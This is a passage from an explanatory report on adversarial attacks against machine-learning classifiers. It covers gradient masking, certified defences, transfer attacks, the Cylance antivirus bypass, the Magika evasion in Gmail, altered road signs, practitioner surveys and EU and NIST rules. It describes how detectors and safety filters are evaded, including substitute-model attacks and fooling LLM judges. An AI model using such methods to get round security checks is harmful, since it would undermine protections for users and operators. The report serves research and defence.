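A common reason defences seem more robust than they are is that they make errors hard to find without removing them. Suppose a classifier rounds every colour value to the nearest of 16 levels before processing the image. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. The measured robust accuracy is therefore high. But a change of 8/255 can still push nearly half of the values to the next level in whichever direction the attacker wants. The attacker can find a good direction simply by computing the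 gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Some defences add randomness, which the attacker can average out over many runs. Others run a search to clean up each image. If a network's gradients are unhelpful, the attacker can use random search, or make adversarial examples on a different network and use them against the target.

One case in the ranking shows that the standard test, AutoAttack, can overstate robustness. Researchers took an adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 66.56% and added a component meant to pull altered inputs back to a stable state. AutoAttack measured the new network's robust accuracy at 71.28%, but its accuracy fell to 64.20% on adversarial examples made on the original network, so it was slightly less robust than before.

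Croce and colleagues therefore accept only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no search when they classify an image. They argue that defences outside these rules, except those with a proof of robustness, often just make gradient-based attacks harder. The rules make a fixed set of attacks more reliable, but they may exclude a defence that works.

Developers testing their own defences can miss an effective attack, and several defences failed even after their inventors had tried to adapt attacks to them. An attack that seems to run normally doesn't prove that the test is sound either. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The loss and gradient direction changed in similar ways across networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

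### What a certificate proves

A certified method avoids this problem by proving, for a particular image, that no change within the perturbation set can alter the prediction. A lemma by Yang and colleagues contains the basic idea. Suppose that no class score can change by more than L for each unit of change in the image, and that the top class leads every other by m. A change of size s can lower the top score by at most L × s and raise another by at most L × s. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

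s < m / (2L)

With a lead of 4 and an L of 50, the image is safe against changes of up to 0.04, a little more than 8/255. It is hard to find a value of L that is both guaranteed and small. Yang and colleagues searched for the steepest direction in their measurements, but such a search can miss it, so the result may be too low to support a proof. Guaranteed upper limits for a deep network are often far too high to be useful, unless the developer trains the network to keep them low.

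RobustBench includes one network trained in this way, from 2020. It is provably correct on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images under every change of up to 8/255. The strongest attack left 32.64% correct, so the proof covers nearly every image on which the network withstands attack. But its standard accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of an ordinary network. RobustBench mostly ranks defences tested by attack, so other certified methods may do better.

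Randomised smoothing, which Croce and colleagues mention as a defence with a provable guarantee, works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies get that label, with p above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

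can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the theorem about spheres. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the safe length is about 0.58. A program has to estimate p from a sample, so in practice the guarantee holds with a very high probability that the developer chooses. More noise allows longer safe distances but makes the images harder to classify.

A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same under the stated changes to the input, and a wrong prediction can be certified as easily as a right one. A proof that covers changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value gives no guarantee if an attacker crops the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

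### Do robust models categorise as people do?

One hope for adversarial training was that a network trained to ignore changes people can't see would come to recognize images more as people do. Some evidence supports this. Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels to which a robust network was most sensitive traced the visible object much more closely than in an ordinary network. In earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, when images were designed so that an ordinary and a robust network would classify them differently, people's judgments tended to match the robust network's.

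Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ran a harder test. They took four of the best robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers labelled differently with high confidence. For example, one might label a picture a lion and another label it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements for each picture.

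The networks agreed with individual participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority answer among the other participants matched individual participants' answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer, the networks did no better than chance.

The design guaranteed that the four scores would average 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with whatever label a person chooses, but not that all four would be so close to 50%. If one of the networks had categorised as people do, it would have matched their labels in most of its disagreements with other networks. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, such a network scored about 86%.

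A comparison without this constraint used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree noticeably more with participants, though a sample of only 17 could easily have missed a weak relationship. The comparison included no ordinarily trained networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training had brought these models closer to human judgement.

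Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's predictions only in a small region around each photograph. Their generated pictures lie outside those regions, where the training objective doesn't directly set the boundaries between categories. This fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that even very robust networks confidently assign a far wider range of images to a class than real photographs of that class cover.

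## How do trained classifiers fail when someone attacks them?

How easily a classifier fails under attack depends on how much access the attacker has. An attacker who has the parameters of an ordinarily trained network can use gradients to find a small change to almost any input that makes the network misclassify it. An attacker who can only query the model needs many attempts. One who can't query it either has to develop the attack on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target. The real attackers that researchers have studied mostly used simpler methods than these.

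### Full access, queries or a substitute

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and black-box if the attacker doesn't. PGD, for example, is a white-box attack.

A black-box attacker who can query the model and see its probabilities can measure the gradient by changing one input value at a time and noting how the probabilities change. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this would take over 150,000 queries for each step of the attack. Practical attacks therefore try random changes to larger parts of the image and keep the ones that help. An attacker who can't query the model at all can train or download a substitute, run a white-box attack on it and submit the results to the target.

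*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared these approaches on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. On an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the LGV attack, which used only a substitute, changed the prediction for 90.1% of the images. TREMBA, which combines substitutes with queries, changed it for 89.6%. Keeping an ordinary network's parameters secret therefore gives little protection.

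Adversarially trained networks resisted the attacks much better. The table shows the share of predictions that each attack changed for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and for Swin-L, a much larger robust network.

| What the attacker has | Attack | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parameters | AutoAttack | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Queries | Square | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| Queries and substitute models | TREMBA | 3.56% | 1.25% |
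| A substitute model | LGV | 2.92% | 1.03% |

The substitutes in these tests were ordinary networks, which probably have different weak spots from a robust target. When Djilani and colleagues used robust substitutes, the success rate of one hybrid attack, BASES, rose from 1.26% to 12.55% on the robust Swin-L but fell from 81.08% to 17.94% on the ordinary ResNet-50. An attacker therefore does best with a substitute trained in the same way as the target, and could use any published robust network to attack other robust networks.

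A model that scores well against white-box attacks can still be easier than other models to fool with black-box attacks. One system that combined a robust network with an ordinary one ranked second against AutoAttack, but seven black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled simpler adversarially trained networks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network made the system vulnerable because it resembles the substitute models used to craft the attacks.

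### How far errors carry over

The linear approximation shows why even a rough substitute can be enough. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the substitute and h the gradient on the target. A gradient sign step computed on the substitute raises the target's loss by about

ε × (h₁ × sign(g₁) + … + hₙ × sign(gₙ))

If all the values of h are the same size and the two gradients have the same sign for a share q of the input values, the rise is 2q − 1 times what a white-box attacker would get. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the white-box attack shifted the score by 0.96. If the signs agree for 60% of the values, the shift is 0.19, still about eleven times what random noise typically produces. The gradient signs of networks trained on similar data tend to agree at least this much because the networks learn many of the same features.

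How well attacks transfer between networks varies widely. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed over a hundred transfer attacks and ran many of them under the same conditions. They computed perturbations for 1,000 images on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks, including VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

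| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowered it on the other two networks. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that the others don't share, much as a model can overfit its training data. OPS, the best method in the review, avoids this by computing gradients under many random transformations and small disturbances, so the effects of features specific to the substitute model tend to cancel out.

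These attacks could change each value by up to 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet, so the rates in the table are not comparable with those in *RobustBlack*. Wang and colleagues also count every wrong answer as a success, including mistakes the network would have made without an attack. This matters most for the adversarially trained network in the review. Nearly every attack was counted as successful on it about 40% of the time, even attacks that hardly transferred to any other network, so most of that 40% is probably ordinary error.

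Transfer is harder when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, rather than any mistake. In a comparison of nine attacks based on transforming the image, the best had an average success rate of 56.6%. On the adversarially trained network, eight of the nine succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while the ninth, OPS, succeeded 45.2% of the time.

### Do hand-designed features resist?

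*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers built on human-designed features resist perturbations, as they should if perturbations only exploit something peculiar to neural networks. It used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a 2005 method that divides an image into small cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. HOG discards much of the fine detail, so one might expect it to remove a perturbation as well.

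The researchers used the neural network VGG-16 to compute perturbations of up to 4/255 for CIFAR-10 images. They then extracted HOG features from the perturbed images and gave them to several kinds of classifier, including support vector machines and decision trees. Accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings, with the largest drop from 78.0% to 31.9%. AlexNet, a neural network used for comparison, lost only 14.4%. In all 32 comparisons involving classical classifiers, perturbations computed with a single gradient step transferred better than those computed with many, which agrees with the review by Wang and colleagues.

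Hsain and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification systems, but their experiment is too weak to show this. They measured accuracy on the same images they used to train the classifiers. In cross-validation, which tests on held-out images, the four classical classifiers scored only between 23% and 41%. Much of the drop in accuracy under attack could therefore come from altering images the classifiers had memorised. They also didn't compare the perturbations with random noise of the same size, and they used only one dataset and one substitute network. The results do show that coarse, hand-designed features don't reliably filter out adversarial perturbations.

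### A malware detector and a video game

In 2019, two researchers at the Australian security company Skylight Cyber found a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network. They studied how the product extracted features from a file and noticed that it strongly favoured files resembling a certain video game. They then added text from the game to malicious files, which didn't change how the malware ran.

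In an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, the researchers say that the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, puts the reported rate at about 85% in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), while Cylance's internal tests gave 50%. According to the center, even an unsophisticated attacker could have used the method, and the effort would have been low at either rate.

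This is almost the same attack that Dalvi and colleagues had analysed in 2004, when their simulated spammer added words typical of legitimate mail. In both cases, the classifier let harmless content outweigh harmful content, and the attacker could add as much harmless content as needed. Malicious programs in ordinary training data are unlikely to contain text from a game, so the average loss doesn't penalise this rule. Training may not be the only cause, however. Cylance had made some unusual design choices so that the model would also recognise files known to be safe, and these may have given the game's text its influence.

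Cylance released a patch three days after it learned of the flaw. The patch removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific strings, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the classifier by manipulating the remaining features. It inferred this from image classifiers and knew of no public evidence on whether the same was true for the structure of files.

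### Thirteen bytes in Gmail

A more recent case involves Magika, a small neural network that Google used to help protect Gmail. Running every specialised malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Magika helps identify each file's type and send it to the right scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker makes Magika misidentify a file. For example, a malicious PDF sent to the scanner for Windows programs may go undetected.

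Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from its beginning, middle and end. Google had published the model, and Gmail used the same parameters, so the researchers could run a white-box attack. They changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works. For seven common file types, changing at most 13 bytes made Magika misclassify the file 90% of the time. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always worked.

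Nasr and colleagues then checked how much secrecy would help. If Google had used a version of Magika retrained from a different random starting point, an attack that was computed on a single substitute model and changed 10 bytes would have worked 35% of the time. But an attacker who trained several substitutes and found changes that fooled all of them could get close to the white-box rate. The researchers therefore worked with Google's engineers to develop a stronger defence, which Gmail adopted. Against the new version, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time.

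With Gmail's permission, the researchers also sent a real malicious PDF through the service to their own account, and it arrived. This was a single demonstration, for which they chose a file that common antivirus programs didn't recognise. They also had to get around other filters that didn't depend on Magika. Still, it shows that an error in one learned component can defeat a larger system, even if that component doesn't itself classify files as safe or dangerous.

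### Altered road signs

Altered road signs are probably the best-known physical attack on a classifier. The attacker can't control individual pixels, and the sign has to fool the classifier from different distances and angles and in different light. Robust Physical Perturbations, a well-known method, searches for changes that work across these conditions. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists this method as requiring full knowledge of the model. It also lists attacks that work without it, using a laser, a light projector or a shadow on the sign.

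An attack that succeeds on most single images may still fail to make a car miss the sign. Suppose a camera records 60 frames as the car approaches, the classifier misreads 90% of them, and the car stops if it reads the sign correctly even once. If the errors were independent, all 60 readings would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. The true figure is higher because the same sticker appears in every frame, which makes the errors correlated. That figure depends on the whole driving system, so it can't be determined by testing the classifier alone.

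Gilmer and colleagues question whether anyone would bother to attack a stop sign with tiny perturbations. Someone who wants cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it over, which takes no expertise, works in any light and fools every model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to handle a missing sign anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a developer should accept more errors on ordinary signs to gain resistance to tiny perturbations.

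### Confident, silent and repeatable errors

These failures differ in important ways from those of a program that crashes or a person who hesitates.

An attacked classifier can give a wrong answer with high confidence. CPO Magazine reported that adding text to one malicious file moved its score in the Cylance product from −999 to 996, where negative scores mean malicious and positive ones harmless. Training with cross-entropy helps to explain this. The loss keeps falling as the model assigns higher probabilities to the correct labels of its training examples, but it doesn't reward lower confidence on inputs unlike those examples. An attack that raises the loss lowers the probability of the correct label. If a two-class model turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a score of 3 means 95% confidence. An attack that lowers the score by 6, to −3, leaves the model just as confident in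 the opposite answer.

The error can also go unnoticed, because an ordinary classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and its output looks the same whether the choice is right or wrong. When Magika mistook the PDF for another type of file, the system simply sent it to the wrong scanner. Developers can add a second model to detect suspicious inputs, but an attacker who knows about it can design inputs that fool both models, and researchers have broken many such detectors this way.

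An attacker can exploit the same error until the model changes. In the Cylance bypass, the same kind of text also worked on hundreds of different files. This is possible when a rule adds up evidence, because harmless evidence counts in the attacker's favour whatever else the file contains. Developers can't correct such a rule as easily as a faulty line of code, because it is spread over many parameters and may also be useful on ordinary files.

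Finally, an attack that causes an error in one model often works on other models, though much less reliably than it works again on the same model. Transfer is more likely when the models have similar training data and designs, and much less likely when the target model has been adversarially trained.

### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on defences against small perturbations doesn't correspond to any specific security problem. They sort attacks by what limits the attacker and look for a realistic example of each kind.

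| Limit on the attacker | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| Nobody may notice any change to a given input | None found |
| The content of a given input must survive | Streaming a pirated boxing match |
| The input must not look suspicious | A disguise that gets past a camera and a guard |
| The input must deliver something | Spam or malware |
| No limit | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

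Malware writers can rewrite as much of a program as they like, as long as it still does its job. They have no reason to start from a random file and change it as little as possible. Nasr and colleagues count changed bytes to compare attacks and defences, but they accept that an attacker doesn't need to keep the number low.

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

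This sample could not have revealed the most successful attacks, because it contained only pages about which the detector was unsure. A good gradient-based attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless. The researchers say they can't yet prove the claim in their title, but other evidence supports it. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions, where simple changes need neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

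Many supposedly real attacks were also demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics carried out some of the best-known "real-world" attacks without malice, sometimes against systems in use, and that it is often unclear who else would want to carry them out. The Cylance and Gmail cases both fit this description, since security researchers found and reported the flaws.

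Deployed models also rarely work alone. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The outer layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. A complex system can also help the attacker, as in Gmail, where the router was easier to fool than the scanner behind it. Nasr and colleagues agree that computing gradients is rarely the easiest way to attack a system, but they present Gmail as an exception because the usual alternative is to disguise the malware laboriously by hand.

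The critics give reason to doubt that robust accuracy at a small ε measures security. A model that scores well may still fail against cropping, added text or an unfamiliar web page. A model that scores poorly may also be safe enough if an attack would cost the attacker more than it earns. In such systems, effort spent resisting tiny perturbations could do more good elsewhere.

But the critics don't dispute that trained classifiers fail when someone chooses their inputs. If old tricks and unfamiliar pages are enough, attackers need less skill than researchers who study gradients assume. The phishing detector was uncertain mostly about pages unlike its training examples, and a low average loss guarantees nothing about such pages. Gilmer and colleagues think the errors that small perturbations expose are worth removing if possible, because removing them would improve the models whether or not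 an attacker would use them.

They also object to blaming machine learning in particular, since people and hand-written programs can be fooled too, and this objection is harder to answer. Before Magika, programs identified file types with simple rules, which attackers could get past by giving a file a misleading header. Google reported that Magika identified file types 12% better than the older rules and let Google send 11% more files to specialised scanners. Replacing fragile rules with a fragile model can still be an improvement, as long as the people who rely on the model don't mistake its accuracy on ordinary files for resistance to attack.

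## Why is robustness missing from ordinary development?

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out examples, which does not measure whether it would withstand an attack. To make the classifier robust as well, they have to decide which attacks matter, accept higher costs and find someone who can test the result. In surveys, few organisations had done this, and the main European rules that would require it do not apply yet.

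### A specification made of examples

A programmer can specify a sorting routine in one sentence: for any list of numbers, it must return the same numbers in ascending order. Because this specification covers every possible input, a tester can check the output for any list, even one chosen to be difficult.

Nobody can write such a sentence for "dog" in terms of pixel values, which is why developers use machine learning. They collect labelled pictures, and the labels take the place of the specification. Each label gives the right answer for one image but not for the images around it. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can usually take 17 settings, so one picture has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions, of which the training set labels one.

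People know without thinking about it that a slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog. A training algorithm uses that knowledge only if a developer builds it into the data, the model or the loss. Adversarial training adds it as a rule that the label must stay the same under every change in the perturbation set. This rule resembles a real specification, but it doesn't determine the right label for images far from the labelled ones, such as a picture of a dog from an odd angle.

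### Fifty networks with the same score

The held-out test can't reveal the gap, because its examples come from the same distribution as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares a good held-out score to a contract that covers average performance on future data from that distribution. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the held-out test but may behave differently on other data.

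Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. With β = 0.3 and D = 10 the growth rate is 0.2 per day, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is also 0.2. Both pairs fit the early data, but in the standard model the first leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once and the second to a peak below 5%. The starting point of the search determines which pair the program returns.

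D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in image recognition. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and repeated its final stage of training 30 times. The stress tests used heavily distorted copies of the held-out images and ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets, in percentage points.

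| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 networks scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images. If those pixelated-image scores follow a bell curve, the best network got about 25% right and the worst about 14%. A developer could not have used the held-out scores to pick the best one, because they showed no clear correlation with the scores on distorted images.

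Language models varied in the same way. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between a version's gender associations for different jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Underspecification explains the differences between the networks, but not the much larger drop in accuracy that they all share. Every ResNet-50 lost more than half its accuracy on pixelated images, whatever its seed. The drop is more extreme under small adversarial perturbations, which reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks to about zero. Nothing in the evidence on implicit bias suggests that developers could find a robust network by trying enough seeds, as they could if it were one of many equally likely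 results of ordinary training.

Individual networks can still have weaknesses that other networks don't share. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network whose first layer has random, fixed weights. A small shift of the inputs, chosen using those weights, roughly tripled the network's error. The same shift barely affected a second network with different random weights, although both had the same error on ordinary data. Nakkiran's perturbations, which caused errors in only one network, may exploit weaknesses of this kind.

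### What a developer has to decide and pay for

To stress-test a model against attacks, developers must first choose a threat model, which specifies the attacks to test, and they have no agreed one to adopt. Someone who builds a road-sign classifier could prepare for stickers, projected light or changes of 8/255 per pixel value, and training against one of these may do little against the others. According to *Ares* (2022), which introduces a simulated contest between attackers and defenders, practitioners don't take evasion seriously because the usual threat model doesn't motivate them and they lack tools for studying more complex attacks and defences.

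Adversarial training multiplies the computing time needed to train a model and usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A developer who uses it accepts both drawbacks for protection against attacks that may never happen.

Developers also find it hard to check whether spending on robustness was worthwhile. Anyone who repeats a test of standard accuracy gets the same figure, but a robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. A developer therefore needs a tester about as skilled as the expected attacker.

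Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even robustness to small perturbations, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved, and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. They argue that large language models have made these problems worse. An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but an attack on a chatbot succeeds when the answer is harmful. Harm has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge. Many of these tests count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless to the attacker. And if a defence filters answers much as the judge does, it can get a nearly perfect score while letting through every harmful answer that the judge misses.

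Attacks are also harder to find. Text changes in whole words or characters, so an attacker can't follow a gradient in tiny steps as with pixels. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find stronger attacks by hand than programs do. Companies also update their models without notice, which can make a published result impossible to repeat.

These arguments apply less to a classifier with a fixed list of labels. A spam filter built on a language model still has a clear measure of failure, because a message is either spam or not. But the spammer may write anything, so the developer can't assume the attack stays within a small ε. Most certificates and much of the theory depend on that assumption.

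### What practitioners know and worry about

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 said that the security of AI systems was important to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 out of 28.) One security analyst, who worried mainly about malware and targeted phishing emails, said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

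These organisations should have been better prepared than most, because they had fairly mature machine learning programmes and 22 of them worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and banking. But some assumed that somebody else had dealt with the problem. Many security analysts expected the algorithms in popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to already be secure against manipulation. Ten organisations used machine learning as an online service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

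When the interviewers asked organisations which attack would harm them most, ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose adversarial examples. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also reports that practitioners worry more about poisoning and theft, while most research on attacks is about evasion. An organisation with these priorities has little reason to pay for adversarial training, which addresses evasion by adversarial examples.

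The same paper cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues, who found that almost two thirds of practitioners considered security important or very important. Yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned, including evasion and poisoning.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung et al., February 2026) surveyed 12 professionals. Those with an education in security (p = 0.035) or work experience in it (p = 0.017) were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning. (A p-value of 0.035 means that if there were no real link, chance would produce one at least this strong 3.5% of the time.) Concern was not significantly linked to education (p = 0.056) or work experience (p = 0.101) in machine learning.

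The sample is far too small to establish that people who build models learn to think about accuracy while people who protect systems learn to think about attackers, though this result would fit that idea. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, leaving only two people for comparison, and the difference between 0.035 and 0.056 means very little. Some respondents were also recruited at a cybersecurity conference. So the survey can't show whether organisations are better prepared now than in 2020.

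### What the law and official guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification and some AI in products already covered by EU safety law. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoning and adversarial examples. The Act puts these attacks under "cybersecurity" and uses "robustness" mainly for errors and faults, so lawyers and machine learning researchers may mean different things by "robustness".

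Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no minimum score, perturbation set or test. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure these properties. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) finds shortcomings in these provisions and discusses how hard they may be to implement given what researchers know about machine learning.

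None of this applies yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The regulation gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the main reasons. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore sell a fragile classifier in November 2027 and leave it in use unchanged.

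In the United States, NIST publishes guidance on attacks but does not enforce it. Its latest taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), is a draft dated 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks against AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to its abstract, the draft includes methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks, which suggests that organisations should expect some attacks to succeed.

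The previous edition, from March 2025, discussed the limits of such methods. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reports that the edition noted a lack of reliable benchmarks for mitigations and said that a good mitigation must also work against unforeseen attacks. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, a co-author of both editions, told SC Media that the 2025 edition explained the theoretical barriers to robust AI so that organisations would look for other ways to protect their infrastructure.

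Vassilev has since published a proof about one such barrier. According to EIN Presswire's *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, he built on Gödel's incompleteness theorems to show that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every possible prompt. He recommends continuous monitoring and updating instead. The result concerns unrestricted prompts, so it doesn't conflict with certificates that cover small changes to an image. It also doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, and a defence can be useful if finding one takes enough time or computation.

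### Can the surrounding system make up for a fragile model?

If the model can't be made secure, developers can try to protect the system around it. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that security specialists already deal with large, unpredictable programs that are hard to interpret. It recommends adapting four of their established practices and reports that these improved the security of the machine learning systems it examined. Article 15 also allows this approach, since it accepts backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

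Limits on access work best against attackers who need feedback from the model. If an attack takes 10,000 queries and the service allows 100 per account each day, the attacker needs 100 accounts or 100 days, and either may attract attention. But the limit doesn't stop an attacker who develops the attack on a substitute model and submits only the finished input. The limit is also hard to enforce when the model runs on the customer's computer, as antivirus software often does.

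An independent check can be very effective, but it has to stay independent under attack. Suppose that two scanners each miss 1% of malicious files. If their errors are independent, only one malicious file in 10,000 gets past both. Suppose an attacker then alters the files so that the first scanner misses 90% of them. If the alteration doesn't affect the second scanner, 0.9% get through, which is still less than the 1% that a single scanner misses without an attack. If the second scanner also misses 90% of the files that pass the first, 81% get through.

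Two networks trained on similar data are therefore a poor pair, however accurate each one is. It is better to pair a network with a check that relies on different information, such as a map of stop signs, or a test that opens an attachment on an isolated machine and records what it does. Making the model more robust still helps. If the attacker could get only 25% of the files past the first scanner, and the second was unaffected, the share that got through both would fall from 0.9% to 0.25%.

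Human review has a similar weakness. Many systems send a case to a person only when the model is unsure, but an attack can make the model confidently wrong, and then nobody checks the answer. Reviewing a random 1% of all decisions avoids this problem. It will almost certainly miss a single attack, but it has a 99% chance of catching at least one of 500 attempts if the reviewer can recognise them. A person can easily see that an altered photograph still shows a dog, but would find it much harder to spot malware hidden in a PDF.

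People may also be too slow to respond to automated attacks and failures of AI agents, as participants warned at a NIST workshop on AI incidents covered in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that conventional monitoring of networks and user accounts may not detect malicious instructions to a model or changes in its behaviour. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* notes that even when a monitor flags a strange input, it is hard to tell an attack from a legitimate input of a kind the model has never seen.

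The approach works least well where the classifier is the only source of an answer. A second check needs another source, and for many images that can only be another classifier or an expert. One model that D'Amour and colleagues tested detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and an important use for it is in places with too few doctors. They compared ten versions that differed only in their random starting point, and performance varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Specialists could check the results, but a clinic with enough specialists to do so would have less need for the model.
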